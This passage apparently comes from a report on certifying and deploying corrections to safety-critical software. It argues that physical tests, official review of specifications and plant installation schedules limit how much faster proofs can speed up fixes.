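Some corrections would still need physical tests even if the rest of their safety evidence could be produced within an hour. A proof about flight control software relies on a model of the aircraft, so a correction that affects handling may require test flights, which depend on the weather and aircraft availability. At a chemical plant, the integrator may have to confirm that the corrected controller closes the real valves in time. Simulators can replace some of these tests, but trials on real equipment cannot run faster than real time.

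The authority must also judge whether the specification is safe and the assumptions are reasonable. At 200 lines an hour, one official would need 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines that the Signal proofs rely on.

Certifying later versions could be much faster. If a correction leaves the specification unchanged, the official only has to confirm that the checker accepted the new proof. An authority could approve a specification once and accept every later version that provably meets it, much as the FDA approves some device changes in advance. This would work for a memory error but not for the parser that trusts any sender, because correcting the parser changes the specification and somebody has to judge the new one. On Rushby's evidence, aircraft software failures came mostly from bad requirements, so the corrections that matter most for safety may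 often be the slower kind.

Producing evidence faster does little to shorten installation. In the controller example, installation takes five months, which exceeds the six weeks that a tenfold rise in discovery would allow. At the plant that waits an average of two years for a shutdown, the exposure time would be 24 months even if correction and reapproval were instant.
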